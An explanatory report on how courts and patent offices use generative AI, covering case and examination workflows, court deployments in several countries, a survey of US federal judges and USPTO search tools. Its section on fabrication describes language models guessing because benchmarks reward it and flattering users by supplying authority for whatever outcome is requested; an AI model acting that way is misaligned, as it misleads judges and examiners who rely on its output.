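# Generative AI in court administration and patent examination

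## What do court staff and patent examiners do, and what can a language model do for them?

Courts and patent offices both receive written requests, compare them with earlier documents and give written answers with reasons. Some now use generative AI tools for part of this work. These tools are built on language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce new text in response to a prompt. People use them to summarise files, sort incoming cases, search for earlier inventions and draft decisions. Judges still sign orders and patent examiners still decide on applications, but the tools help with the large amount of reading, searching and drafting that comes first.

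Court and patent examination procedures differ from country to country. The United States is a convenient example because its official handbooks and training slides describe both in detail.

### A civil case, from complaint to signed order

A plaintiff opens a civil case by filing a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's public guide, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for a remedy. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) covers what happens next. It is a manual for law clerks, the lawyers who work directly for a federal judge. (The clerk's office is something else: the registry that keeps the court's records.)

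Staff in the clerk's office give each new case a docket number and open a docket sheet, the running record of every filing and ruling. A random process picks the judge. Some judges, or their law clerks, then skim new complaints for cases that look frivolous, fall outside the court's jurisdiction or need urgent attention. A language model could help with this triage. It could also copy names, dates and amounts into the court's templates. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), include this copying among many possible uses.

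Fewer than 2% of federal civil cases go to trial. Far more often, the judge rules on a motion, which is a party's request for a decision, such as dismissing the case. The law clerk reads the motion, the response and the briefs, and compares each side's version of the facts with the exhibits and sworn statements, since the parties nearly always omit or slant some of the facts. For a long file, a model could produce a chronological index, or a document that sets the defendant's answer beside each of the plaintiff's arguments.

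The law clerk then does the research, checking the cases that the lawyers cite and looking for binding precedent that both sides missed. The Federal Judicial Center tells clerks to read opinions in full, to separate what a court decided from what it said in passing, and to find out whether a later court has overruled the decision. A model could quickly list and summarise relevant cases, but the clerk would still have to do all three of those tasks.

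The law clerk then writes a memo with a recommendation, and often a draft order. Many clerks start from an old order, and a common mistake is to leave in details from the old case. Some judges instead tell the winning side to draft the order, and a law clerk compares the draft with the judge's ruling. A lawyer's wording, including any errors, can then end up in the court's order. A model could write the first draft for either the clerk or the lawyer.

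The Federal Judicial Center recommends that a second law clerk check the draft's citations before the judge signs, because a fresh reader catches more, and that clerks trace factual statements to the original transcript or exhibit rather than to a brief. A model could flag inconsistencies between documents, though CEPEJ wants a judge to verify that any machine summary is faithful to the original. After the judge approves and signs the order, the clerk's office enters it on the docket and notifies the lawyers. A model could at most propose the wording of the docket entry.

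### A patent application, from filing to grant or refusal

A patent lets its owner keep others from using an invention, and its claims set the limits of that right. Each claim is a single sentence that defines what the applicant wants to own. *The patent examination process* (Smith, 2024), a training course at the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes how an examiner reaches a decision on the claims.

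The examiner first checks that the application is complete and carries the right classification codes, which sort inventions by technology. These codes guide the search, so a wrong code can lead the examiner to search the wrong technology. *904.02(a) Classified Search* (2022), a section of the office's examining manual, directs examiners to cover every class pertinent to each type of invention claimed, starting with the classes most likely to contain relevant results. A language model could suggest codes and point out parts missing from the application.

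Next the examiner reads the claims, giving the words their broadest reasonable meaning in light of the description, and breaks each claim into its elements. A model can split the claims and explain unfamiliar terms, but the examiner has to decide how broadly a word applies, because that is a legal judgment.

The examiner searches for prior art, which is roughly everything public before the application's effective date that can count against it. Prior art can be in any language and any form, including theses, videos and blogs. US regulations require "a thorough investigation of the available prior art", as Nolan and Chang note in *Understanding the patent examination process* (2020), a presentation from the patent office's training staff. Under *904.02 General Search Guidelines* (2022), another section of the manual, the examiner plans the search by identifying the field, choosing the tools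 and working out a strategy for each. A model could propose synonyms and queries or summarise a foreign document, while a search engine can rank documents by their similarity to the application.

The examiner then uses the results to decide whether the invention is new and whether it was obvious. Smith explains both tests with one example, in which claim 1 covers a vehicle with four wheels, a fabric top and a seat. The applicant has a car in mind, but the examiner finds an earlier document describing a Conestoga wagon, the covered wagon of the American frontier. A claim is not new if a single earlier document describes every element of it. The wagon is a vehicle with all three features, so claim 1 fails.

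Claim 2 adds a heated steering wheel, and whether it fails depends on which document the search found. The wagon has no heated steering wheel, so claim 2 is new. To assess obviousness, however, the examiner may combine documents, and a publication about an SUV shows a heated steering wheel. A person of ordinary skill, here a vehicle technician, would not have combined it with the wagon, which has no steering wheel and no electricity. But if the search had found a 1957 convertible with a cloth top, fitting the SUV's heated wheel to that car would have been an obvious step, and claim 2 would fail as well.

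A model could draft a chart that matches each element of a patent claim to a passage in the prior art. The examiner would have to check every match and guard against hindsight, because the test is whether the invention was obvious just before the filing date. If the model was trained on later text, that text may well have described the invention.

The examiner sets out the result in an office action, a written list of objections with detailed reasons. The applicant replies with arguments, amended claims or, usually, both. If some claims still fail, the examiner can issue a final office action. The applicant may then file a further reply, pay for continued examination, or appeal to a panel of three administrative patent judges. If the applicant does nothing, the application is abandoned. If the claims pass, the examiner allows the application and the office issues the patent. A model could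 draft the office action or summarise the reply. The wording of an office action matters because, once the application is published, the public can read it and courts can rely on it in later disputes over the patent.

### Classifiers, search engines and text generators

People often use "AI" for three different tools in these workflows: generative systems, search engines, and predictive systems, which find patterns in past data. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, distinguishes generative systems from the other two.

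A classifier attaches a label, such as "urgent", "probably out of time" or a patent class. In principle, it is simple to check by having a person independently label a sample of the same items and counting the disagreements. A search engine returns existing documents in order of relevance, so the main risk is that it leaves out a relevant document or ranks it too low for anyone to open. A model that writes text is the hardest to check, because any sentence may contain a new error and the output does not mark which ones do. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different occasions, as Ferrari and colleagues point out, so one correct answer does not guarantee that the next will be correct.

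These categories overlap in practice. Staff can use a language model as a classifier by asking it only for a label, and many AI research assistants add a text generator to a search engine. Knowing which part produced the text on the screen helps staff check it.

### How a language model produces text, and why it fabricates

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Given some text, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this process checks whether a cited case exists, so the software can produce a citation with plausible party names and a plausible volume number for a case that does not exist.

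Fabrication is output that presents something without a source as fact, such as a case or quotation that does not exist. Most of the literature calls this hallucination, but CEPEJ defines hallucination more broadly to include output that contradicts a source the model was given.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace fabrication to the statistics of training. Their argument starts from a yes-or-no question: is this statement valid? Anyone can turn a model into a judge of that question by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, apart from some correction terms that are often small,

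error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging validity.

A language model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that let it tell valid from invalid, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. It can get Einstein's birthday right because that date appears so often. The same is probably true of legal citations. A landmark case appears in thousands of documents and an obscure ruling in one or two, and nothing about a dispute predicts the page number on which its judgment begins.

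Developers then refine the model, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

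Human feedback can push in the same direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews the finding that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. A law clerk who asks a model for authority in favour of one outcome may therefore get it even if the law doesn't support that outcome.

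Whether fabrication can be eliminated is in dispute. CEPEJ calls it inevitable, or at best something that courts can mitigate, and cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system which answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never fabricate. Both can be right, because such a system would be nearly useless for drafting an order. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but courts and patent offices mostly need longer answers.

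### What retrieval changes

Many legal and patent tools use retrieval-augmented generation. Software first fetches documents from a chosen collection, such as a database of judgments, and puts passages from them into the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with references. Several studies have found that this reduces fabrication, and the references let a person check the answer against the source documents.

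Search does not stop a model from guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that the ordinary tests developers tune models to still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

A model can also misread a real source. Suppose the search returns a genuine appeal judgment in which two judges ruled for the tenant and one dissented, and the summary presents the dissent as the ruling. A clerk who checks only that the case exists and the citation is correct will miss the error. Similarly, a patent claim chart might say that a wagon in an earlier document has a steering wheel when it doesn't.

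The search can also miss relevant documents. The controlling precedent may use different vocabulary from the query, or the one relevant thesis may be in Korean and outside the collection. Opening every cited document exposes invented or misread sources, but someone has to search again by another route to find missing ones.

### The human check and the pressure on it

All of this leaves a person as the safeguard, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Researchers can measure automation bias as over-reliance, which is how often users accept a wrong suggestion, especially on questions they would have got right alone.

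Heavy workloads make these tools attractive to courts and patent offices. Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, according to Ferrari and colleagues, and India's lower courts had a backlog of 40 million cases. Pakistan's courts also have a long backlog. CEPEJ adds staff shortages, mass claims and repetitive drafting to the courts' problems. Patent offices have backlogs too, and they track pendency, the time from filing to grant or abandonment. For each application, examiners must search a growing body of material.

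Courts and patent offices must also give reasons for their decisions. A court order needs a factual or legal basis, and an examiner who rejects a claim must explain why. A language model can write plausible reasons in seconds, which saves time where the reasoning is routine. But it also means that a well-argued draft is no longer decent evidence that somebody has read the file.

Judges who use the tools seem aware of the trade-off. The National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 American judges in late 2025 for its *Judicial use of generative AI*. The judges named efficiency as the main benefit and fabrication as a leading risk, and all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". The interviewers chose them as early adopters, so their agreement is weak evidence of what judges in general think.

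Time is the harder constraint. The average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per case, which also has to cover any procedural rulings. If a model writes the draft, opening each of its citations has to fit into the same hour.

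## Which courts use generative AI, and for which tasks?

Every judge in England and Wales can use a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Brazil's higher courts have built drafting systems, and China's Supreme People's Court has launched a national legal model. In the United States, judges mostly choose among commercial products, while a few state courts run pilots. Judges who describe their own use mainly mention reading, research and preparing for hearings. Few American federal judges report using a model to draft court documents, although Brazil and China have built tools to do this.

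### Transcription and anonymisation

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) runs the courts of England and Wales. Its one-page plan of April 2026 lists four uses of AI that the service is "exploring": transcription support, case summarisation, search and anonymisation (HMCTS, 2026). In a speech that month, Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court and the judiciary's lead judge for AI, said the judges were "looking at" an in-house transcription tool together with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI*, 2026).

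In February 2026, the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, announced an expansion of AI in courts and tribunals to cover transcription, summaries of judgments and case scheduling, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation (Sargeant, 2026). The judges said transcription was still in development two months later.

India's law minister told parliament in July 2026 that Digital Courts 2.1 helps judges dictate orders and judgments, according to the news agency IANS (2026) in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests*. The tool turns speech into text and also translates. In Shanghai, a criminal-court assistant called System 206 transcribes hearings and labels each speaker as judge, prosecutor or defendant, according to Ferrari and colleagues. If the court keeps a recording, anyone who doubts a line of a transcript can replay the passage, but to check a summary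 of the same hearing they would have to read the whole transcript.

English judges already use a language model for anonymisation. Family courts in particular often have to remove identifying details before they can publish a judgment. The judge writes the judgment as usual, and the AI then suggests what to take out. Some judges told Birss that, besides names, the tool had picked out combinations of facts that could identify someone. For example, a village, a parent's job and a child's rare illness might each be harmless alone but could together identify one family.

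The judge accepts or rejects each suggestion and remains responsible for the published version. Rejecting a needless suggestion takes seconds, but a combination of details that both the judge and the tool miss is published.

### Summaries, chronologies and hearing preparation

Judges in England and Wales have had Copilot Chat on their internal platform since April 2025. In a First-tier Tribunal decision published four months later, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), one of them disclosed using AI. According to Sargeant, the tool was Copilot and this was the first such disclosure in England and Wales.

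The case concerned eleven tax appeals worth about £15 million. The taxpayers asked Judge Christopher McNall to make HMRC, the tax authority, hand over more documents, and he granted part of the application. He used AI mainly to summarise the parties' papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did not use the tool for legal research. He described the weighing of the arguments as "entirely mine".

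McNall also said the case was suitable because it was a discrete procedural dispute that he decided without a hearing, on written arguments alone. He heard no witnesses and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. A summary is fairly easy to check in these conditions because everything it should contain is in the documents in front of the judge.

He added that judges generally do not have to describe their preparatory work. Published decisions are therefore a poor guide to how many judges use the tools.

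In the United States, the most detailed account comes from Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that Rodriguez usually starts preparing for a hearing by giving the relevant filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. He estimates that a law clerk would need 30 minutes to an hour for the timeline alone. He may then ask the tool for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument.

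Rodriguez gave the example of an age discrimination case in which one side asks for judgment before trial. Such a request can arrive with volumes of evidence, including transcripts of witness interviews. He would upload everything and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. He would have to read the transcripts to find out whether the tool had missed any, which is the work he hoped to shorten. Rodriguez says he also does his own preparation and calls the tool "an extra set of eyes".

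Other federal judges have tried generative AI for similar tasks, including procedural histories, hearing questions and jury instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). *Beyond the Anecdotes*, from Montreal's Cyberjustice Laboratory, summarises a webinar on interviews with early adopters. Some judges ask AI for a short primer on an industry's vocabulary before an expert witness testifies. Others record committee meetings and have a tool write the minutes and list who agreed to do what.

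Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called MARIA at the end of a case, to draft summaries of its opinions and headnotes, the short statements of the ruling that appear at the top of published opinions. The justices can edit and approve these drafts. Because they helped decide the case, they are better placed to notice a mistake than a judge who reads a machine summary of an unfamiliar file.

### Legal research

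Research is the most common use of generative AI that American federal judges report. Many of them use it through databases they already subscribe to, such as Westlaw, whose AI features find cases and write an answer with links to them. Judge Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing Learned Hand, a tool for judges made by a start-up of the same name. She asks it for the controlling authorities in California on a subject and then asks more specific questions. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, said at a conference that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

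A judge can also limit the sources a generative AI tool uses. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026), an article from the institute of Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw, covers a webinar in which Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, described how she does this. Braswell uploaded the federal rules of civil procedure, her district's local rules and standing orders. She told the tool to answer only when a rule supported the answer, to cite the rule every time and to flag any question it could not answer. She uses the tool to look up procedure and accepts that some risk remains. This small-scale retrieval suits procedure because the rules fit into one short collection.

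The Indian government's National Informatics Centre has also developed a research tool for judges, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant. It was still in the pilot phase in July 2026, according to the minister's reply that month.

A few American appeal judges have asked chatbots what words mean. In a 2024 insurance case, the issue was whether installing a ground-level trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and other models, and described the results in a separate opinion. The majority decided the appeal without settling the word's meaning. In a later case, Newsom asked three models ten times each about a multi-word phrase, because dictionaries tend not to list such phrases. The wording of the answers varied, but he found them useful. He regards language models as one source to use alongside dictionaries and the traditional rules for reading a text.

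In 2025, judges on the District of Columbia's appeal court were more sceptical of a similar use. In a case about a dog left in a hot car, they doubted that ChatGPT's answer was a good stand-in for common knowledge. A model's training text is not a survey of what ordinary people know, and asking the model the same question ten times shows only how much its answers vary.

### Drafting decisions

Brazil has gone furthest with systems that its courts own. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a Brazilian federal judge, describe three besides MARIA:

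- ASSIS, at the Rio de Janeiro state court, connects to the court's case management system. A judge can request a draft decision or a summary based on the case file and existing case law.
- Logos, at the Superior Court of Justice, helps prepare draft rulings and assess cases, especially where many appeals raise the same issue.
- ChatJT serves the labour courts. Its developers trained it on labour rulings from every level, so that judges' drafts would follow the prevailing precedents.

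The National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of all Brazilian courts except the Supreme Court, supplies shared infrastructure. Its Codex database combines more than 337 million proceedings from the courts' separate filing systems. The council also runs Sinapses, a national platform on which courts must register their AI tools, so a court building a drafting tool can find out what others have already built.

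China's courts began automating judgments before chatbots became popular. Their "smart court" programme combines online hearings, large databases and AI tools. Since 2015 it has included systems that search for similar cases. A judge uploads a complaint or hearing record, and the software finds comparable judgments, analyses their outcomes, and can calculate an expected sentence and draft a judgment. These systems vary by province. In Hangzhou, a system called Xiao Zhi 3.0 analyses filings, summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents. One widely publicised case there took less than 30 minutes from start to finish.

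In 2024 China's Supreme People's Court introduced FaXin, a national language model meant partly to help with judicial paperwork. Its database holds 320 million legal documents and related entries. Ferrari and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Lim and Akdemir reporting that FaXin alerts supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendation. The court also keeps a timestamped record for the judge's performance review. If that is right, a Chinese judge has a personal reason to agree with the software that a Brazilian judge using ASSIS lacks.

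The evidence on China is weaker than that on Brazil, because Ferrari and colleagues had to rely on public documents and other researchers' work. They say it is unclear how many Chinese decisions involve AI. Studies of System 206 suggest that its performance in practice has not matched its publicity, with uneven benefits and use mostly in simple, high-volume cases.

Three American judges who use AI to help draft rulings, Rodriguez, Jessner and Christopher Patterson, say they decide the outcome themselves before drafting. Rodriguez sometimes has a tool draft a ruling in areas of law he knows particularly well. Patterson, chief judge of Florida's 14th Circuit, compares an AI draft to a template to which the judge adds facts, case law and findings.

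When Birss has finished writing a judgment, he asks Copilot to find internal inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree with its suggestions, but he has clarified wording as a result. In May 2026, he hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would go too far, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). A practical advantage of his method is that he has already worked through the case and written his reasons before he uses the tool, and if it misses an inconsistency, the judgment is no worse than it was before.

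Judges also use AI to explain rulings. Braswell uses it to put legal language into plain language when she speaks from the bench to people without lawyers. She also offers them plain summaries of her written decisions, but she does not use AI to draft those. Some early adopters have a model rewrite a ruling at a sixth- or eighth-grade reading level.

In April 2025 Scotland's courts service said that it was not using AI for any form of judicial decision-making and was not considering doing so.

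### Triage

Much of the AI that sorts cases is predictive rather than generative. Brazil's Supreme Court introduced VICTOR in 2019 to help with appeals that must raise a question of general importance. Its developers trained it on 28 established themes. It flags a possible match or returns "inconclusive", and a civil servant makes the final decision. At the country's Superior Court of Justice, Athos groups appeals that raise similar questions, so that one ruling can settle many cases. In Palm Beach County, Florida, software reads new filings, extracts the relevant data and fills in docket sheets.

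England plans to use AI assistants for triage and other tasks in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) presents the plan as a response to record backlogs. Scottish Legal News's *England: Judges to test AI assistants* reports that the Ministry of Justice will trial the assistants for analysing case material, doing legal research and identifying cases that are ready for trial. Judges also want to group similar proceedings, according to So's *UK Government to develop artificial intelligence legal assistants* (2026).

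If a tool for identifying trial-ready cases wrongly marks a case as ready, somebody will notice when the trial cannot start. Missing a ready case is harder to notice, because the case waits longer and people may not connect the delay with the software.

The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on a tool that checks whether requests for default judgments meet the legal requirements. This task falls somewhere between triage and deciding cases, since a request with a detected defect should not be granted.

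### What is routine and what is a pilot

The table separates tools that courts have introduced from those they are testing. A launch date shows when a tool became available but not how often judges use it.

| Court | Tool | Intended users | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, all courts | Copilot Chat | All judges | Available since April 2025 | Sargeant |
| England and Wales, Crown Court | AI legal assistants | Judges | Trial announced June 2026 | Computer Weekly |
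| Brazil, Supreme Court | MARIA | The justices | Launched December 2024 | Ferrari and colleagues |
| Brazil, Superior Court of Justice | Logos | The court's judges | Launched February 2025 | Ferrari and colleagues |
| Brazil, labour courts | ChatJT | Labour judges | Launched; newer version works inside the case system | Ferrari and colleagues |
| China, national | FaXin | Judges, lawyers and the public | Launched November 2024 | Ferrari and colleagues |
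| India, national | Legal Research Analysis Assistant | Judges | Pilot in July 2026 | IANS |
| Los Angeles County Superior Court | Learned Hand | Judges handling certain civil motions | One-year pilot announced March 2026 | Wu |
| Florida, 14th Circuit | AI research and drafting tools | Judges and staff attorneys | Test on old and active cases | Wu |

Learned Hand says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its product. The National Center for State Courts has counted more than 50 courts that are testing AI tools for research, document review or case management, a tiny share of the at least 15,000 state and municipal courts in the United States. Individual judges may be using AI in many other courts.

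In the United Kingdom, Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or development across administrative, civil and family justice, including some outside the courts. Few have a published evaluation.

### How many judges use AI?

The best figures come from a survey of American federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a five-minute survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, and 112 (22.3%) answered. Rodriguez is one of the researchers, though only his Northwestern colleagues saw the raw responses. Linna says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had a random sample.

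The survey did not define AI. It listed twelve products, from ChatGPT to Westlaw's AI research, and asked how often the judge used each one at work, with five possible answers from "daily" to "never". The researchers classified each judge by the tool that he or she used most often:

- 22.4% used at least one tool daily or weekly.
- 19.6% used one monthly.
- 19.6% used one rarely.
- 38.4% had never used any of them at work.

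About 62% of the judges had used a listed tool, but a third of those users had done so only rarely. The most common product was Westlaw's AI research, which 38.4% had used at least occasionally, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. No judge reported using ChatGPT daily.

A smaller share of judges reported using AI in answer to a second question, which was about tasks. Of the 110 judges who answered it, 30.0% said they used AI to do legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Two used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and eight to draft other documents, such as letters. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions", but the survey had no follow-up question about what those two meant.

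This time 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of these respondents had just said that they used one of the listed tools, including three who did so weekly. The researchers suggest oversight or infrequent use as explanations. Some judges may also not think of a Westlaw feature as AI. The share of users therefore depends on the question, at 62% for the earlier one and 49% for this one.

Non-response adds more uncertainty to the 62% figure than chance does. With 112 answers, chance alone gives a margin of about nine percentage points either way, assuming the judges who replied resemble those who did not. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used a listed tool, the true share in the sample would be 14%. That assumption is extreme, but judges who like AI may well have been keener to answer. On the other hand, some judges may not have replied because they use AI and prefer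 not to say so. Response rates also differed, from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeal judges, only six of whom replied.

Jaitley and colleagues also asked judges about their staff's use of AI, but did not survey the staff. Judges reported somewhat more AI use for research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves. Several did not know what their staff used, so the real figure could be higher. One judge recalled a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was.

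The interviews with early adopters describe how enthusiastic judges work with AI, for example by practising on a presentation before using it on a case, or by asking one model to write a precise prompt for another. The interviews can't establish how common these practices are, but the survey gives a rough idea. It suggests that few federal judges yet draft rulings with AI regularly.

### Approved tools and private chatbots

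A court that supplies a tool can choose where the data goes and train people to use it. In England and Wales, judges may decide whether to use AI, but the judiciary tells them to use only systems they are sure are secure. Birss said court data should be kept out of public chatbots because entering it could break data protection law and the chatbot might learn from it. Judges now have two approved systems, the secure version of Copilot and one that the courts service and the Ministry of Justice developed in-house.

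Many Brazilian judges began using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, often through personal subscriptions, while their courts were still building official tools. They used the chatbots to summarise files, transcribe testimony, compare witness statements and draft questions. Judicial schools offered courses on the subject, which filled quickly. Brazil has therefore had both official and private use, but a list of deployments includes only the official tools.

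Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, reports that one South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile car payments and another tested it on dubious citations. Reconciling payments can be more than clerical work, because the total can decide a dispute over a debt. The judiciary's AI policy was still a draft in October 2026.

In American federal chambers, the rules on AI use depend largely on the judge. Jaitley and colleagues asked judges about their policy for their chambers staff. A third permitted AI use, including 7.4% who also encouraged it. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Court administration had not offered AI training to 61% of the judges, or they were unsure whether it had.

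Braswell keeps her work and personal accounts separate and removes identifying details from her prompts. She forbids her clerks to upload sensitive information or delegate core functions to an AI tool. The survey covered which products judges used, but not whose account they used or what they uploaded. A judge who uses ChatGPT through a court's secure contract would therefore give the same answer as one who pastes a sealed file into a free account.

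Some AI use takes place outside court computers. Speakers at the early-adopter webinar warned of "shadow use", in which people hide their use of AI because they fear sanctions. Judges can also receive AI-assisted research indirectly. One respondent to the federal survey reported using no AI tools but receiving research findings from a spouse who used them.

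## Which patent offices use generative AI, and for which tasks?

In spring 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) still barred its patent examiners from using generative AI for official examination, though it has required them to use AI search tools on every application since July 2025. The office gave generative tools first to other staff, including administrators, supervisors and the attorneys who examine trademark applications.

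According to *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), the law firm Snell & Wilmer's account of an April 2026 webinar by four senior officials, the office has for years used "traditional AI" to classify applications and rank search results. Much of what the office calls AI is of this kind, which does not write text. It began using generative AI more recently.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is the example here because its officials have described individual tools, and who may use them, in public notices and testimony to Congress. Other offices may be ahead of it or behind it. In October 2025 the USPTO, the European Patent Office and the Japan Patent Office agreed to set up a joint working group on AI, as the USPTO's director reported in March 2026 (Squires (2026), in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). The USPTO also pursues its AI policy in a group of five that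 includes these offices and their Korean and Chinese counterparts, but this cooperation is not evidence of which tools each office's examiners use.

### Search and classification

The USPTO received about 475,000 new patent applications in the 2025 fiscal year. When the year ended in September, 788,229 applications were waiting for a first examination.

The office began using AI in patent examination in 2021, when it launched a system that classifies patent documents automatically. Later that year it released a search tool called More Like This Document, and in 2022 it added Similarity Search.

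Similarity Search is part of Patents End-to-End, the examiners' main search platform. It takes the text of an application and returns a ranked list of earlier documents, according to *AI Use at the USPTO*, an overview by another law firm, Osha Attorneys. In an ordinary keyword search, the examiner has to guess which words an earlier inventor used. Someone searching for a "vehicle" with a "fabric top" may not think to type "covered wagon". A tool that compares whole descriptions can in principle find the covered wagon document anyway, but the examiner still has to read it and decide what it discloses.

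The tool ignores drawings. Osha Attorneys point out that this is a particular weakness in mechanical and chemical fields, where a figure can show clearly what is hard to put into words. It also makes the tool useless for design patents, which protect how a product looks.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) introduced DesignVision, an AI image search tool for design patent examiners, in the summer of 2025. Examiners can search with up to seven images at once, weight some images more heavily than others and focus on particular visual features, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The tool covers more than 80 registers worldwide. The office has also asked suppliers about AI image search for finding prior art, according to FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*.

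In June 2025 Greg Vidovich, the acting deputy commissioner for patents, said examiners had used AI search almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) gives this figure for Patents End-to-End as a whole, but Vidovich was probably counting only the AI searches. With about 475,000 new applications a year, 850,000 uses come to fewer than two per application, which is far too few to include every query that examiners type.

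Vidovich expected close to a million uses in the 2025 fiscal year. Usage counts from after July 2025 are weaker evidence of whether examiners find the tools helpful, because examiners now have to use them.

The USPTO has kept adding to its search tools, deploying three enhancements to Similarity Search in February 2026. A month later, its commissioners told a conference that examiners would get further AI tools for prior art search and pre-examination work within weeks (Robertson, 2026, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*).

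Squires says AI has led examiners to put foreign prior art on the record more often and made the office less dependent on contractors, but he gave no figures for either. The first change would be a real gain if it is confirmed.

The backlog figures don't show how much the AI search tools have helped, because the U.S. office made several changes at once. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report from Congress's audit office, lists expanded AI search as one of three measures to reduce the backlog, alongside heavier workloads for examiners and less training. The backlog fell from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, while the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. Squires had told Congress to expect longer waits for a time, because examiners were working through the oldest applications first.

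### The ASAP! pilot, step by step

In October 2025 the USPTO began offering AI search results to applicants as well. The Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot, or ASAP!, gave them a list of possible prior art before an examiner had looked at the application. USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), the official notice, sets out the procedure:

1. **The applicant files a petition.** It had to arrive on the same day as the application itself, with a fee of $450 that the office later waived. Only new applications for ordinary (utility) patents qualified. Designs, plants and follow-up applications did not.
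2. **The office decides on the petition.** It did so only after routine pre-examination checks. An applicant whose petition failed could not correct it or file another.
3. **The software searches.** It used the application's classification codes, description, claims and abstract to look for similar material, including in US patents, published US applications and foreign patent documents.
4. **The applicant receives a notice.** This listed up to ten documents, from most to least relevant in the tool's ranking, with a search string for retrieving the American ones.
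5. **The applicant chooses what to do.** Doing nothing was allowed. The applicant could also amend the claims, ask the office to postpone examination, or abandon the application and ask for a refund of the search fee and any excess claims fees.
6. **The examiner takes over.** He or she considered the listed documents in the same way as others in the office's search files, but had to cite one only when relying on it to reject a claim.

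Suppose the applicant with the four-wheeled vehicle from the Conestoga wagon example had joined, and the notice had listed a patent on a covered wagon. The applicant could have added the heated steering wheel to claim 1 before an examiner read the claim. Normally the applicant would learn about the wagon patent from the first office action, which took 22.2 months on average in February 2026.

The notice listed each document's number, date, inventor and classification, but contained no written analysis. It did not identify the passage that made a document relevant or the claim it could be used to reject, so the applicant's lawyer had to read up to ten patents to work that out. ASAP! was therefore a search tool, more likely to return irrelevant documents or miss relevant ones than to fabricate content.

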